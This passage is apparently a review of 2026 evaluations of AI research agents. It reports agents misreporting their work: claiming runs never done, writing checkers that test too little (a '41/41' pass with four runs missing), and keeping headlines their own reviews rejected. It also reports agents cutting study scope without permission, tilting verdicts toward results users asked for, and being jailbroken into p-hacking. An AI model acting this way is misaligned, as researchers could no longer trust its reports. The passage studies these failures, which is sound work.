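An odd exclusion rule in a report may look like selective analysis when it is only a mistake. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) tested agents on converting data to a common format, a task with no hypothesis to favour. The data came from eight published studies that recorded the activity of large groups of neurons in mice. An agent received the paper, data and code of one study and had to convert its data. Zhang and Branson's program then used the converted data to predict the animal's behaviour or features of its task from its neural activity.

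Claude Code and Codex each attempted every dataset three times, for a total of 48 runs. All 48 finished and produced usable files, but only 11 passed every check of format, summary statistics and prediction accuracy. These checks were somewhat too strict, since some runs failed only because they used a different but valid unit. Two human evaluators therefore also graded 1,236 individual decisions each against solutions written by experts. The agents made acceptable choices on most steps but seldom completed a whole conversion without an error.

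Agents made errors such as keeping the wrong trials or neurons, choosing an unsuitable time resolution or assuming that a variable meant what its name suggested. Few of the errors were programming failures. In more than a fifth of the subtasks, the same agent received different grades on repeated runs, and in about 5% of them its grades ranged from matching the expert solution to plainly incorrect.

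The agents had no preferred result, so these mistakes are not selective analysis, but they become dangerous when someone later chooses among the runs. In one run, Claude Code averaged the neural activity over such long intervals that much of its variation over time disappeared, yet its predictions were more accurate than the expert solution's. Someone choosing among several runs by accuracy would have favoured this faulty one.

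Other agents were poor at finding these errors. Without the expert solution, a Claude judge caught 28% of the decisions that the first human evaluator had marked as faulty, and a Codex judge caught 56%. About two thirds or more of their warnings were about decisions that the evaluator had accepted. When given the expert solution, they caught 72% and 86%, but still raised many false alarms. The second human evaluator caught 60%, with far fewer false alarms.

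Newer models did better. The best combination Zhang and Branson tried, Claude Opus 5 with improved instructions, scored 91% on average, but some runs still contained errors.

### Asking for a supporting result

A user who wants a certain answer may also ask for it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this on the immigration surveys that Miao and colleagues used. The hypothesis was that immigration reduces support for social policy. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under each of three sets of instructions. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, analysed the data and gave a verdict on the hypothesis.

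With neutral instructions, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates in its 20 runs and Codex produced 359. Most of these estimates were compatible with no effect. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 runs and Codex in 3.

The second set of instructions gave the agents a belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and a preference for tougher immigration laws. Both agents changed some of their methods, but the average estimate barely changed. The number of supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

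In the third set, the agent was asked to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code now declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs. Its estimates changed much less. The average share that was significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's verdicts hardly changed, with 5 supporting the hypothesis.

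The request for supporting results mostly changed how Claude Code got from its estimates to a verdict. In many of the neutral runs, the plan contained a rule for reaching the verdict, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under the request for supporting results, 12 of the 20 plans had no explicit rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. Of the 9 neutral runs whose plans had no rule, only 2 ended in support. (The paper's counts of plans with a rule differ slightly between passages.) Less often, the agent lowered an existing standard. In one such run, it adopted a new rule after seeing the results and counted 16 of 18 estimates in the expected direction as support.

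This is an unusually clear case of selection at the reporting stage. Claude Code's verdicts made it look as if the evidence had reversed, even though the distribution of its estimates suggested that the request had done little. A rule written down before the results would help here, provided that the agent cannot leave it out. Claude Code was following an instruction to select, and Alizadeh and colleagues warn against reading the finding as deliberate deception. The finding also rests on one agent and one research question.

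The Stanford technical report *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (2026), by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, tests whether agents refuse such requests. It uses political science datasets with null results, so an agent that reports a clear effect has probably searched for an analysis that produces one. As Miao and colleagues summarise the findings, explicit prompting could "jailbreak" the agents (get past their refusals) and lead them to inflate their estimates, while a neutral request, or one that only indicated the desired direction, had modest effects. The agents' resistance therefore seems to have depended on how the user phrased the request. Bertran and colleagues cite the same report as evidence that models can adapt their conclusions to what the researcher seems to want.

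### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Opposing beliefs, with a compulsory search | Reported estimates 0.020 apart on immigration |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Anti-immigration belief or none | Average estimates almost unchanged |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Request for supporting results or none | Supportive verdicts: Claude Code 2 to 18 of 20, Codex 3 to 5 of 20 |
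| Bertran and colleagues | Sceptical or convinced persona | Modest change in verdicts |
| Bertran and colleagues | Sceptical persona or strongest instruction to find support | Supportive verdicts up by 34 to 66 percentage points |

The results on belief alone are the hardest to reconcile. Miao et al. and Alizadeh et al. used the same surveys and nearly the same question, but only Miao et al. found that a belief changed the estimates.

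The two studies made different comparisons. Miao and colleagues compared pro-immigration agents with anti-immigration agents, using the one estimate each agent chose. Alizadeh and colleagues compared anti-immigration agents with neutral ones, using the average of all the estimates in a run. If pro- and anti-immigration beliefs shift estimates equally in opposite directions, a comparison with neutral agents should find about half the gap, and averaging the whole run excludes any effect of choosing which estimate to report. But these differences cannot be the full explanation, because in Miao and colleagues' experiment the averages of all the specifications in a round also drifted apart.

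The compulsory search probably matters more. Miao and colleagues' agents had to revise their analysis nine times, each time with the earlier results and a reminder of their perspective. In the first round, before any revisions, the opposing personas' results hardly differed. If the experiment had stopped there, its findings would have matched those of the other two studies, that belief alone does little. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, which may have limited how much a belief could affect the analysis, but Miao and colleagues still found a gap on immigration when they did the same.

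Alizadeh and colleagues asked only for defensible analyses, and Bertran and colleagues presented the search as a stress test of the data. Neither request necessarily looks like misconduct to an agent, so an agent that refuses open requests to cheat may still comply with these.

Models also differ in how they respond to such instructions. The same request greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts but barely affected Codex's. Under Bertran and colleagues' strongest instruction, the auditor excluded 84% of the runs by Qwen3 Coder but 32% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. A finding that "agents" resist or obey such instructions may therefore hold for only one model, and perhaps only until its next version.

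None of these studies varied the number of rounds, the reminders and the model one at a time, so nobody yet knows how much each contributes. Repeating the immigration experiment without the reminders would test their effect, and the 40 runs needed would cost only about $67 at Miao and colleagues' prices.

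## Declaring the work finished before it is

Miao and colleagues' agents had at least run the analyses they reported. An agent can also mislead without looking for a favourable result, by stopping early and reporting the work as finished.

### How an agent decides to stop

An agent's run ends when the harness reaches a time or step limit, or when the model produces output that the harness treats as final, such as a reply with no tool call. In *BixBench3*, a test of agents on computational biology, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave the agent a "submit" tool that handed in its answer and ended the run. If the agent never used it, the harness stopped the run after 24 hours or 5,000 messages.

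Nothing in this loop compares the work with the assignment unless somebody adds a test. The model decides that it has finished as it decides everything else, by producing text that fits its current input. After hours of work, that input may no longer include everything that happened earlier. Koch and colleagues' harness, for instance, condensed the conversation whenever it reached 90% of the length the model could process at once. An agent that once wrote "all models fitted" in its notes may later treat the note as evidence, although it is only the agent's own earlier claim.

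Programmers sometimes restart an agent that stops too soon and tell it to review its work, a method known as the Ralph Wiggum loop. *Into the Unknown* adopted this method because agents in early trials often ended the session without a complete submission. It relaunched each agent up to five times in the same workspace, stopping earlier if the agent judged its own submission complete. Relaunching helps when an agent has left something visibly undone, but it does little when the agent wrongly believes the work is complete, because the loop ends when the agent says it is done.

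### Four cases

Suppose the researcher in the supplement study asks an agent to fit twelve models of sleep to data from all 1,200 people and test one of the models on the 300 held-out people.

The agent may stop early, for example with seven models fitted and five result files missing. This is usually easy to notice because someone who opens the folder can count the files.

The agent may also run a reduced study. Because the models are slow, it fits all twelve to a random 200 of the 1,200 people. Every file exists and the code ran without errors. If the report gives the sample size as 200, the result is less precise but honest. If it still gives 1,200, or no number, the reader will trust the estimates too much. These two cases correspond roughly to "premature termination" and "laziness" in *FIRE-Bench*'s list of errors.

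In the third case, the agent writes a script to confirm that the work is complete, but the script tests too little. It might count twelve result files without checking how many people's data each model used. The agent then declares the analysis complete and can cite a passed test.

Finally, the agent may report work it never did, such as the test on the held-out people. Readers can detect this only by comparing the report with the execution log.

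One run can contain all four. For example, an agent might skip a resource-intensive step, check only the steps it ran, and then describe the full plan in its report as if it had completed it. The report is then false even though the agent didn't invent any numbers.

### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* is a good test of whether agents finish their work, because the agents had ample time and knew the rules. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. About half the problems were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

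Each scientist also stated what a follow-up paper would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 turned these statements into a task description and a list of grading questions, to which the scientists made 112 edits. The agents received the task description, the original paper, its code and its data. The description included rules of conduct, such as requiring every number in their papers to trace back to a log entry. The agents had internet access, powerful computers and no time limit. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and the resulting 135 papers took about 1,943 hours in total, or about 14 hours each.

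A paper had to meet three conditions:

- Integrity: it contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
- Completeness: the agent has handed in everything the task required.
- Sufficiency: the work reaches the scientific goals that the scientist set.

GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times. A paper passed a question only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings, and it met a condition only if it passed every question on that condition.

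None of the 135 papers was sufficient, so none met all three conditions. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. Twenty-one papers, all from three agents, passed on integrity, and the other 114 failed.

| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity question (of 15) | Papers that passed at least 90% of them (of 15) | Average share of integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 98% |
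| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90% |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 54 to 67% |

Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 did not match their own code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed the agent had completed work it had not done (a paper could have more than one fault). Only two reported results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

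Missing records were even more common than false claims. Of all 135 papers, 128 lacked adequate versions of the required files, such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation or a training log for each repetition, while 83 missed the scientific targets. Readers need these files to check whether the agent did what the paper describes.

### The checker that found 41 of 41

To find out how the agents went wrong, the researchers chose three behaviours in advance and had Claude Opus 5 look for them in the logs of 64 runs. Three people then checked each of its 192 judgements. They agreed on 156 and settled the other 36 by discussion.

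Lenient self-verification occurred in 58 of the 64 runs, meaning that the agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Insufficient backtracking occurred in 34 runs, where the agent noticed an unmet requirement and documented it or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it. In 21 runs the agent reduced the scope of the study without permission.

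In the researchers' list of audited runs, lenient checking appears in all 52 runs by six of the agents and in 6 of the 12 by GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the only one of these seven agents to have any papers pass on integrity.

In one example, Claude Fable 5's completion check passed even though four planned experiments had never started. The agent had planned to test four families of mathematical functions, called kernels, at two values of a parameter, n_k = 6 and n_k = 7, but its launch script listed these families only at n_k = 7. It then wrote a second script to check whether all the experiments had finished, and reused the launch script's list instead of going back to the plan. The second script found output for every run on that list and reported "41/41" with nothing missing. Counting the four missing runs at n_k = 6, the result would have been at most 41 of 45.

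The checker the agent had written correctly confirmed that every run on the launcher's list had produced an output. That was useful, since runs often crash, but the agent needed to know whether every run in the plan had produced one. The agent never checked that the list contained the whole plan. Running the checker again could not reveal the mistake, because the checker used that faulty list to define "complete". The agent still relied on the checker in later reviews.

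A better checker would take its list of runs from the original plan, and would have named the four missing runs. If the agent copies the plan incorrectly, the checker will repeat the mistake, so it is safer for the researcher or the harness to supply the list.

### Other checks that tested too little

In a study of quantum simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 had to run its method on four test problems, each on two hardware layouts, A and B. Its checking script listed all eight combinations but tested only the four on layout B. The agent then recorded a pass for all four problems on "both topologies", although it had skipped two computationally demanding runs on layout A. In its log of attempts, it argued that those runs would have given the same results as ones it already had. That may be correct, but the task required the runs, and the summary implied that the agent had done them.

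Checks can also measure the wrong thing. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a script that searched its paper for formatting errors, leftover placeholders and outdated phrases. The script found none, and the agent announced that every check had passed. About 300 steps later, it noticed that a table listed only 17 of the 27 quantities its model used. By the end, it reported that it had found nine substantive errors by reading the finished text from start to finish, and that its automated searches could not find them.

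A check can be accurate without measuring whether the study succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method for modelling materials that beat the existing one when trained on 80% of the data but did worse than it on the full dataset. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also missed the required data efficiency and did worse on all three additional materials. The agent then wrote the paper and checked that its experimental records were complete. *Into the Unknown* counts this as insufficient backtracking. That label is debatable because the agent reported the shortfall and, on an open problem, nobody knows how much more work would have been enough.

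### Longer runs were not better

In *Into the Unknown*, agents that ran longer tended to do worse, although one might expect the opposite if agents tend to stop too early. The researchers compared pairs of agents on the same problem using Somers' D, which is roughly the share of pairs in which the longer run scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The average for integrity was −0.31 (95% interval −0.45 to −0.17). Without ties, this would mean that the longer run scored lower in about 66% of pairs. The average for the scientific questions was similar, at −0.32.

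This mostly reflects differences between agents, because some of the slowest agents were also among the weakest. In an earlier set of 105 papers by seven agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest median run, at 19.5 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the shortest, at 2.9 hours. When the researchers compared the same agent's work on different problems, the relationship disappeared. It averaged −0.02 for integrity and −0.06 for the scientific questions, with intervals that included zero.

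Extra time may still help. Agents chose when to stop, and they probably spent longer on problems they found difficult, which would hide any benefit of the extra hours. Measuring that benefit would require stopping the same agent at different times on the same problem. Even so, a long run is no reason for a reader of the finished paper to assume that the agent did all the work.

Koch and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology, where the best scores came at intermediate levels of computing effort. Models that scored at least 0.40 out of 1 used between 28 and 179 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per task, while lower-scoring models used between 8 and 285 million.

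### How much the 114 failures mean

One failed question fails the whole paper, so an agent that is likely to pass any single question can still fail when there are many. This strict rule explains many of the failures among the three best agents. When the researchers lowered the bar to 90% of the questions, the number of papers that passed on integrity rose from 21 to 31, and all ten additional papers came from those three agents. The other six agents failed a third or more of the integrity questions on average, and none of their papers reached 90%.

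Some failed questions reflect only minor errors, so a count of violations cannot separate a slip from an invented experiment. One task required ten repetitions of each method with different random numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the simplest method only once, because it involves no randomness and would give the same result each time. Its own file count showed the single run, but it still claimed ten repetitions for all five methods. The claim was false but did not affect the result, and the researchers wrote in their notes on this run that such gaps are not evidence of fictitious runs.

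The choice of judge is a more serious problem. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including 15 it had written, and its own papers received the best marks. It may well have been the best agent, but a model may also favour work that resembles its own. The researchers chose it over Claude Opus 5.5 because its verdicts were more stable. When each model graded the same 52 papers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave a consistent verdict on integrity for 45 and Claude Opus 5.5 for 36. The researchers point out that a consistent verdict can still be wrong. The second model in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' audit was much more lenient.

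The researchers also compared the judge with the scientists who had set the problems. The scientists read papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written which. GPT-6 Astra agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. The grading questions covered 94% of their 133 criticisms about major weaknesses, and the judge agreed with 83% of those. The judge therefore tends to find the faults that scientists find, but the comparison did not measure how often it objects to something a scientist would accept. The scientists were also not asked specifically about integrity, so the failure count of 114 has weaker support than the finding that no paper reached its scientific goal.

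The figures also come from different sets of papers. The counts of failures and violations cover all 135, while the 64 audited runs come from the earlier set of 105. According to the text, the audited runs span all nine agents, but the list of these runs includes only seven. It leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents that did best on integrity, so the finding of 58 lenient checks in 64 runs may be too pessimistic about the newest models.

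### Early stopping among other errors

Two biology benchmarks show how often agents stop early or hand in placeholders, compared with how often they make ordinary analytic mistakes. In *BixBench3*, 13 models each tried to repeat the analyses of 20 published studies from the raw data. The instructions named the methods and the files to produce, 138 in all. On average, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of a study's files closely enough to preserve their main biological meaning.

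Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each of the 260 runs with up to ten types of failure. Premature termination was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring group of runs as in all runs, and it occurred only once among the 65 best runs. Placeholder output and analyses of fewer samples than required were also more common in the weakest runs. Wrong settings were less common in those runs, probably because an agent has to get some way into an analysis before it can choose them.

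Part of this pattern follows from the scoring. A missing file scores zero, so a run that stops early will tend to score low. GPT-5.5 also had access to the scores when it assigned the labels, and it was one of the models tested. The label includes runs that hit the time limit as well, so it overstates how often agents declared the work complete too early.

The most common mistakes in *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) were ordinary. The benchmark's 97 tasks consist of 662 smaller questions, which the agent receives one at a time and answers by writing a file. Shaked and Nagisetty tested 14 combinations of model and harness. They had Claude Opus 5 label the failed answers to a sample of 150 questions, using the ten types of failure from *BixBench3* and three of their own.

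The most common problem in every combination was a result set that was too broad, too narrow or chosen by the wrong criterion, which accounted for 25 to 71% of the labels. For example, a question might ask for the few genes that distinguish one cell type, and the agent would submit every gene that passed a threshold. Synthetic or placeholder output accounted for at most 7% of the labels and missing answers for at most 5%, except with Grok 4.3, where the figures were 20% and 13%.

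Grok 4.3 also stood out in a second analysis, which grouped failures by their descriptions. Half of its grouped failures were answers it had written from memory without opening the data, compared with at most 7% for any other combination. The label for placeholder output covers such answers as well as obvious dummy values. Shaked and Nagisetty found that their judge mostly gave the same labels twice, but they did not compare it with human reviewers.

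These low figures are not directly comparable with the 68 false claims of completed work among 135 papers, because they are shares of failure labels, not percentages of answers with a problem. The larger difference is in the assignment. In *OmicsBench*, the agent writes one file per question and is told that an answer it describes but does not save scores zero, so it has little opportunity to claim work it has not done. In *Into the Unknown*, it has to plan dozens of runs, keep records of them and describe them all in a paper. Claude Opus 5, which took part in both tests, rarely submitted placeholders or left out answers in the biology tasks, but it claimed work it had not completed in 11 of its 15 papers.

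## Leaving contrary evidence and known faults unresolved

An agent can do all the assigned work, report its numbers correctly and still draw a conclusion that its own output contradicts. Suppose the agent in the supplement study switches to the wrist-tracker data, which count a night without the tracker as zero hours of sleep. Supplement users forgot to wear the tracker more often, so their average falls to five hours, and the agent is about to report that the supplement reduces sleep.

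To avoid this, the agent has to look at the right output, such as a plot of the hours slept, because the table of estimates will not reveal the problem. It then has to notice the spike at zero, attribute it to a fault in the data rather than to some people having a bad night, and refit the model with the zeros treated as missing. If it fails at any of these steps, the reader gets the same wrong report, and only the log can show which step failed.

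### Looking, noticing and believing

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the first three steps in detail in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. They asked agents to analyze an experiment in which researchers use light to alter the activity of fruit flies' neurons and film the flies' behavior. Getting from the videos to a statistical result takes seven stages, some of which can take an expert months to program.

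Four agents attempted each stage three times: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and a third harness, Terminus-2, with each of the two models. To pass, an agent's program had to perform nearly as well as the scientists' own. In the table, a score of 1 is the passing mark.

| Stage | What the agent's program had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Follow several flies through a video | No trial passed; average scores 0.005 to 0.044 |
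| Registration | Put all the flies' paths into one coordinate system | Mostly passed, but one agent never did |
| Keypoint tracking | Locate 21 points on each fly's body | Three agents averaged about 1.4; the fourth averaged 0.46 and never passed |
| Behaviour features | Calculate measures of behaviour from given equations | Nearly all trials passed |
| Walking | Decide whether each fly is walking forward | Nearly all trials passed |
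| Gait | Decide when each leg is on the ground | 2 of 12 trials passed |
| Statistical comparison | Test whether the light changed the flies' steps | Agents with Claude Opus 4.6 solved it; the two with GPT-5.4 averaged 0.73 and 0.93 |

The agents did well at keypoint tracking and walking, where they had labelled examples and a numerical score to improve. In every keypoint tracking trial with more than one version of the program, the last version was better than the first. For body tracking, the agents had no correct answers to compare with and had to judge for themselves whether the program worked. In 6 of the 8 body tracking trials with several versions, the agent did not submit its best one, and in 4 it submitted one worse than its first. One submitted program placed every correct detection to the side of the fly and often detected flies that were not there. Body tracking is also a hard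 problem, so the missing score may explain only part of the difference.

Claude Code and Codex can open images, and they often plotted their results to check them. Horstmann and colleagues went through these checks by hand. Sometimes the image revealed a fault that the agent then fixed, and sometimes there was no fault to find. The other checks failed in three ways, which match the first three steps:

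- Mistargeted: the agent looked at an image that could not answer its question.
- Latent miss: the image showed a real fault, but the agent misread it or did not see it.
- Dismissed: the agent saw the fault and explained it away as harmless.

All three failures were common. On every task where the agents opened images, failures outnumbered improvements. The classification relies partly on the agents' stated reasons, so it is clearer that a fault remained than whether the agent missed it or dismissed it.

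Agents can also misread numbers. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra describe four attempts to automate machine-learning projects with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, three of which failed. The agents described degenerate outputs, such as a prediction error of exactly zero, as "successful hypothesis validation". An error of zero on real data usually means that the model has seen the answers or that the program is comparing the data with themselves. In another case, the agents kept testing a hypothesis although the baseline method performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison with it meaningless. Trehan and Chopra did not count how often the agents made such mistakes.

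An agent can also act on a false warning. In four cases in the fly study, an agent stopped a training run because it thought the run had taken 13 to 42 times longer than it had. It had mistaken total processor time for elapsed time.

### Known faults in submitted work

An agent may find a fault in its work, accept that it is serious and submit the work anyway. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, researchers at Prentis AI and elsewhere built 100 tasks from published papers. Each task described what scientists knew and what remained unresolved, but left out the paper's method and findings. The agent planned a study, searched the literature, ran experiments, analysed the results, wrote a report and reviewed it. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task once, for 800 runs in total.

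In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a severe flaw during its review but did not fix it before handing in the work. This was the most common of the 45 types of failure the researchers distinguished.

In one of these runs, an agent compared a simple, interpretable model with a neural network for forecasting how much heating and cooling a building needs. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, explaining 7.6% of the variation when, as the agent noted, more than 60% is typical. In its review, the agent wrote that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic forecast for comparison, but it did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

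Another agent had to raise its average score across six problems. One problem scored −12.1, which brought the average down to −2.03. The agent correctly identified this problem as the main obstacle, made one unsuccessful attempt at it, and spent the rest of its budget raising a different score from 0.38 to 0.79. This improved the average by 0.07, whereas moving the worst score halfway to zero would have improved it by about 1. The agent had concluded that the worst problem had too little data, which may have been true, but it never went back to check.

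Premature termination, where an agent gave up at the first sign of technical trouble, was much rarer, at 16.1% of runs. This figure does not include agents that wrongly declared their work complete. All runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, and the researchers could not rule out that these caused some of the early stops.

An AI judge assigned the labels. Human experts first read complete runs and sorted the faults into types. Three experts then labelled 50 runs, refining the definitions over five rounds until they largely agreed. The judge could read each run's logs, code, data and report, and had to cite evidence for each fault, such as a log line or an exact number. On the 50 runs, 85% of the judge's labels matched the experts', and it found 81% of the experts' labels. If these averages held for uncorrected faults, the judge's wrong labels and missed ones would roughly cancel, and the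 true figure would be about 87%.

But the averages may not hold, because the researchers did not publish the judge's accuracy for each type of failure. They consider its findings less reliable for the group of failures that includes uncorrected faults, since it has to assess what the agent understood. The judge also had to write a section on every stage of the run, which may have led it to find faults. The agents had to review their own work, so they were bound to write some criticism. Admitting a weakness in a scientific paper is not necessarily wrong, but the agent in the heating study went wrong by keeping a headline that it had rejected in its own review.

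### Evidence that does not change the answer

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents treat evidence as they work. The study covered more than 25,000 runs in eight domains with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and observing what happened.

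Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a balanced sample of the logs as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and marked which steps were connected. In 68% of the logs, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in only 26% it revised a hypothesis at least once because of contrary evidence. Two people checked the labels on 25 logs and mostly agreed with them.

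The 68% is the share of logs in which this happened, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The rate was highest, at 82%, on tasks with a known procedure, which the agents often solved, and lowest, at 60%, on tasks that required hypotheses. Many of the unused results may have needed no response, and an agent may also use a result without writing that it did. The lack of revision is more worrying on the hypothesis tasks, where even the best agent scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two tasks. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

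Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models by altering the data and checking whether the answer changed, so they did not have to interpret what the agents wrote. For 18 multiple-choice questions about genes and cells, they prepared versions of each dataset in which the evidence for the correct answer was missing or pointed to another option. Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data.

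When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents stated in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. One agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was not in the dataset and still chose it as "the only option left". Much of this happened because the questions offered no way to abstain. When Zhang and Li added an option saying the data were insufficient, the agents chose the original answer less than half as often.

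When the evidence is reversed, the agent has no such excuse, because the data support a different option. The Claude agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. A biologist might have good reason to distrust data that contradict well-established facts, but would be expected to say so. In most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict. Two GPT-5.6 models behaved much like the Claude models.

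### When a study needs a new design

Sometimes an agent can fix a fault only by redesigning the whole study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model for tables was built on. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers for each question, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

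The agents did all the engineering. They repaired failing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but the graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the detection study, the agent considered six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, after small tests. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent raised the same objection in its own final review, writing that six hand-designed measures could not establish a general conclusion.

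Both agents had a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance across about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This is proper when the evidence falls short, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results in the final papers. But the agents had the time and money to collect better evidence, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol had similarly acknowledged that it missed its goals in *Into the Unknown* and then written the paper.

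The instructions may have contributed to these problems, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same problems, although this agent used its whole budget in a little over two days. Two research questions are still a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers are known to doubt that AI research will soon be automated.

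### Possible causes

None of these studies establishes why agents leave problems unresolved, but some explanations have better support than others.

Trehan and Chopra suspect that agents report success despite known faults because of how developers train the underlying models. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters prefer agreeable answers, a model may learn to report success instead of raising doubts. They did not test this explanation, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study behaved differently, giving up attractive claims in favour of negative results. A direct test would show a model the same faulty output before and after this training and compare its responses.

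Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that scientists learn through years of practice to ask what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong, and that current models do not do this reliably. Their evidence for the claim about models is the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, which shares two authors with their paper, so the paper adds an interpretation but no independent support.

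Agents may also lose track of instructions during long runs. When Horstmann and colleagues gave agents the instructions for all seven stages at once, nearly half of the model files the agents submitted for keypoint tracking and walking broke the required format. Agents working on one stage at a time did not make such basic errors. Kirgis and colleagues' agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them.

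It is less clear that forgetting makes agents ignore contrary evidence. The runs in Zhang and Li's study averaged between five and six tool calls, so the agents had little time to forget anything. Kirgis and colleagues had to reset one of their agents 14 times and the other 5 times because of a software bug. Each reset lost some context, yet the two agents failed in much the same way.

Weak knowledge of the field explains some mistakes. One of Trehan and Chopra's agents did not realise that the learning method Dreamer has to collect new data as it learns. But the agents in the fly study knew a good deal about how flies walk. In the gait task, 10 of the 12 final programs measured leg movements relative to the fly's body, which the instructions had not suggested, but only 2 of the 12 passed.

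The harness may also be at fault. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* points out that nothing forced the agents to change a report after a damning review, and suggests that the harness could reject the report until either the result or the claim changes. The study did not test this. By contrast, Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that work on the harness alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning. However, they compared only two simple harnesses, which differed mainly in how the model requested its tools, and neither made the agent respond to contrary evidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that ties every change in an agent's belief to a specific piece of evidence. Agents using it revised their stated beliefs, sometimes from likely to unlikely or the reverse, but they assigned these beliefs themselves, so the revisions do not show that their conclusions became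 more accurate.

The explanation with the strongest experimental support is that agents trust what they already know over the data. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of their tasks with meaningless codes, in both the data and the questions. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but with data it hardly changed, so they could still do the analysis. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents' knowledge of biology was therefore part of the problem in these tasks, although the codes also removed other hints that the names carry, and ten tasks are not many.

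## Optimising a score that does not match the scientific question

An agent that responds to every result can still go wrong if those results are misleading scores. Many agents change a model or program, score it, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat this up to several hundred times.

Suppose the agent in the supplement study searches for the best model of sleep quality, scoring each candidate by the correlation between its predictions and the sleep ratings of the 300 held-out people. This score is noisy, because another 300 people would have given a slightly different correlation. It can also measure the wrong thing, as in the earlier run where the agent raised its score by adding "feels rested in the morning". The agent may also be able to alter or bypass the score, for example by editing the script that computes the correlation or by reading the 300 ratings. More data would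 reduce the noise but would not fix the other two faults.

### Why the best score is too high

A candidate's observed score has two parts:

observed score = true quality + error

A model's true quality is the score it would get on an unlimited number of new people. Its test score differs from this by an error that depends on which people happen to be in the test. For a single model chosen in advance, the error averages zero. But the highest-scoring model out of many was probably helped by luck, so its test score is too high on average.

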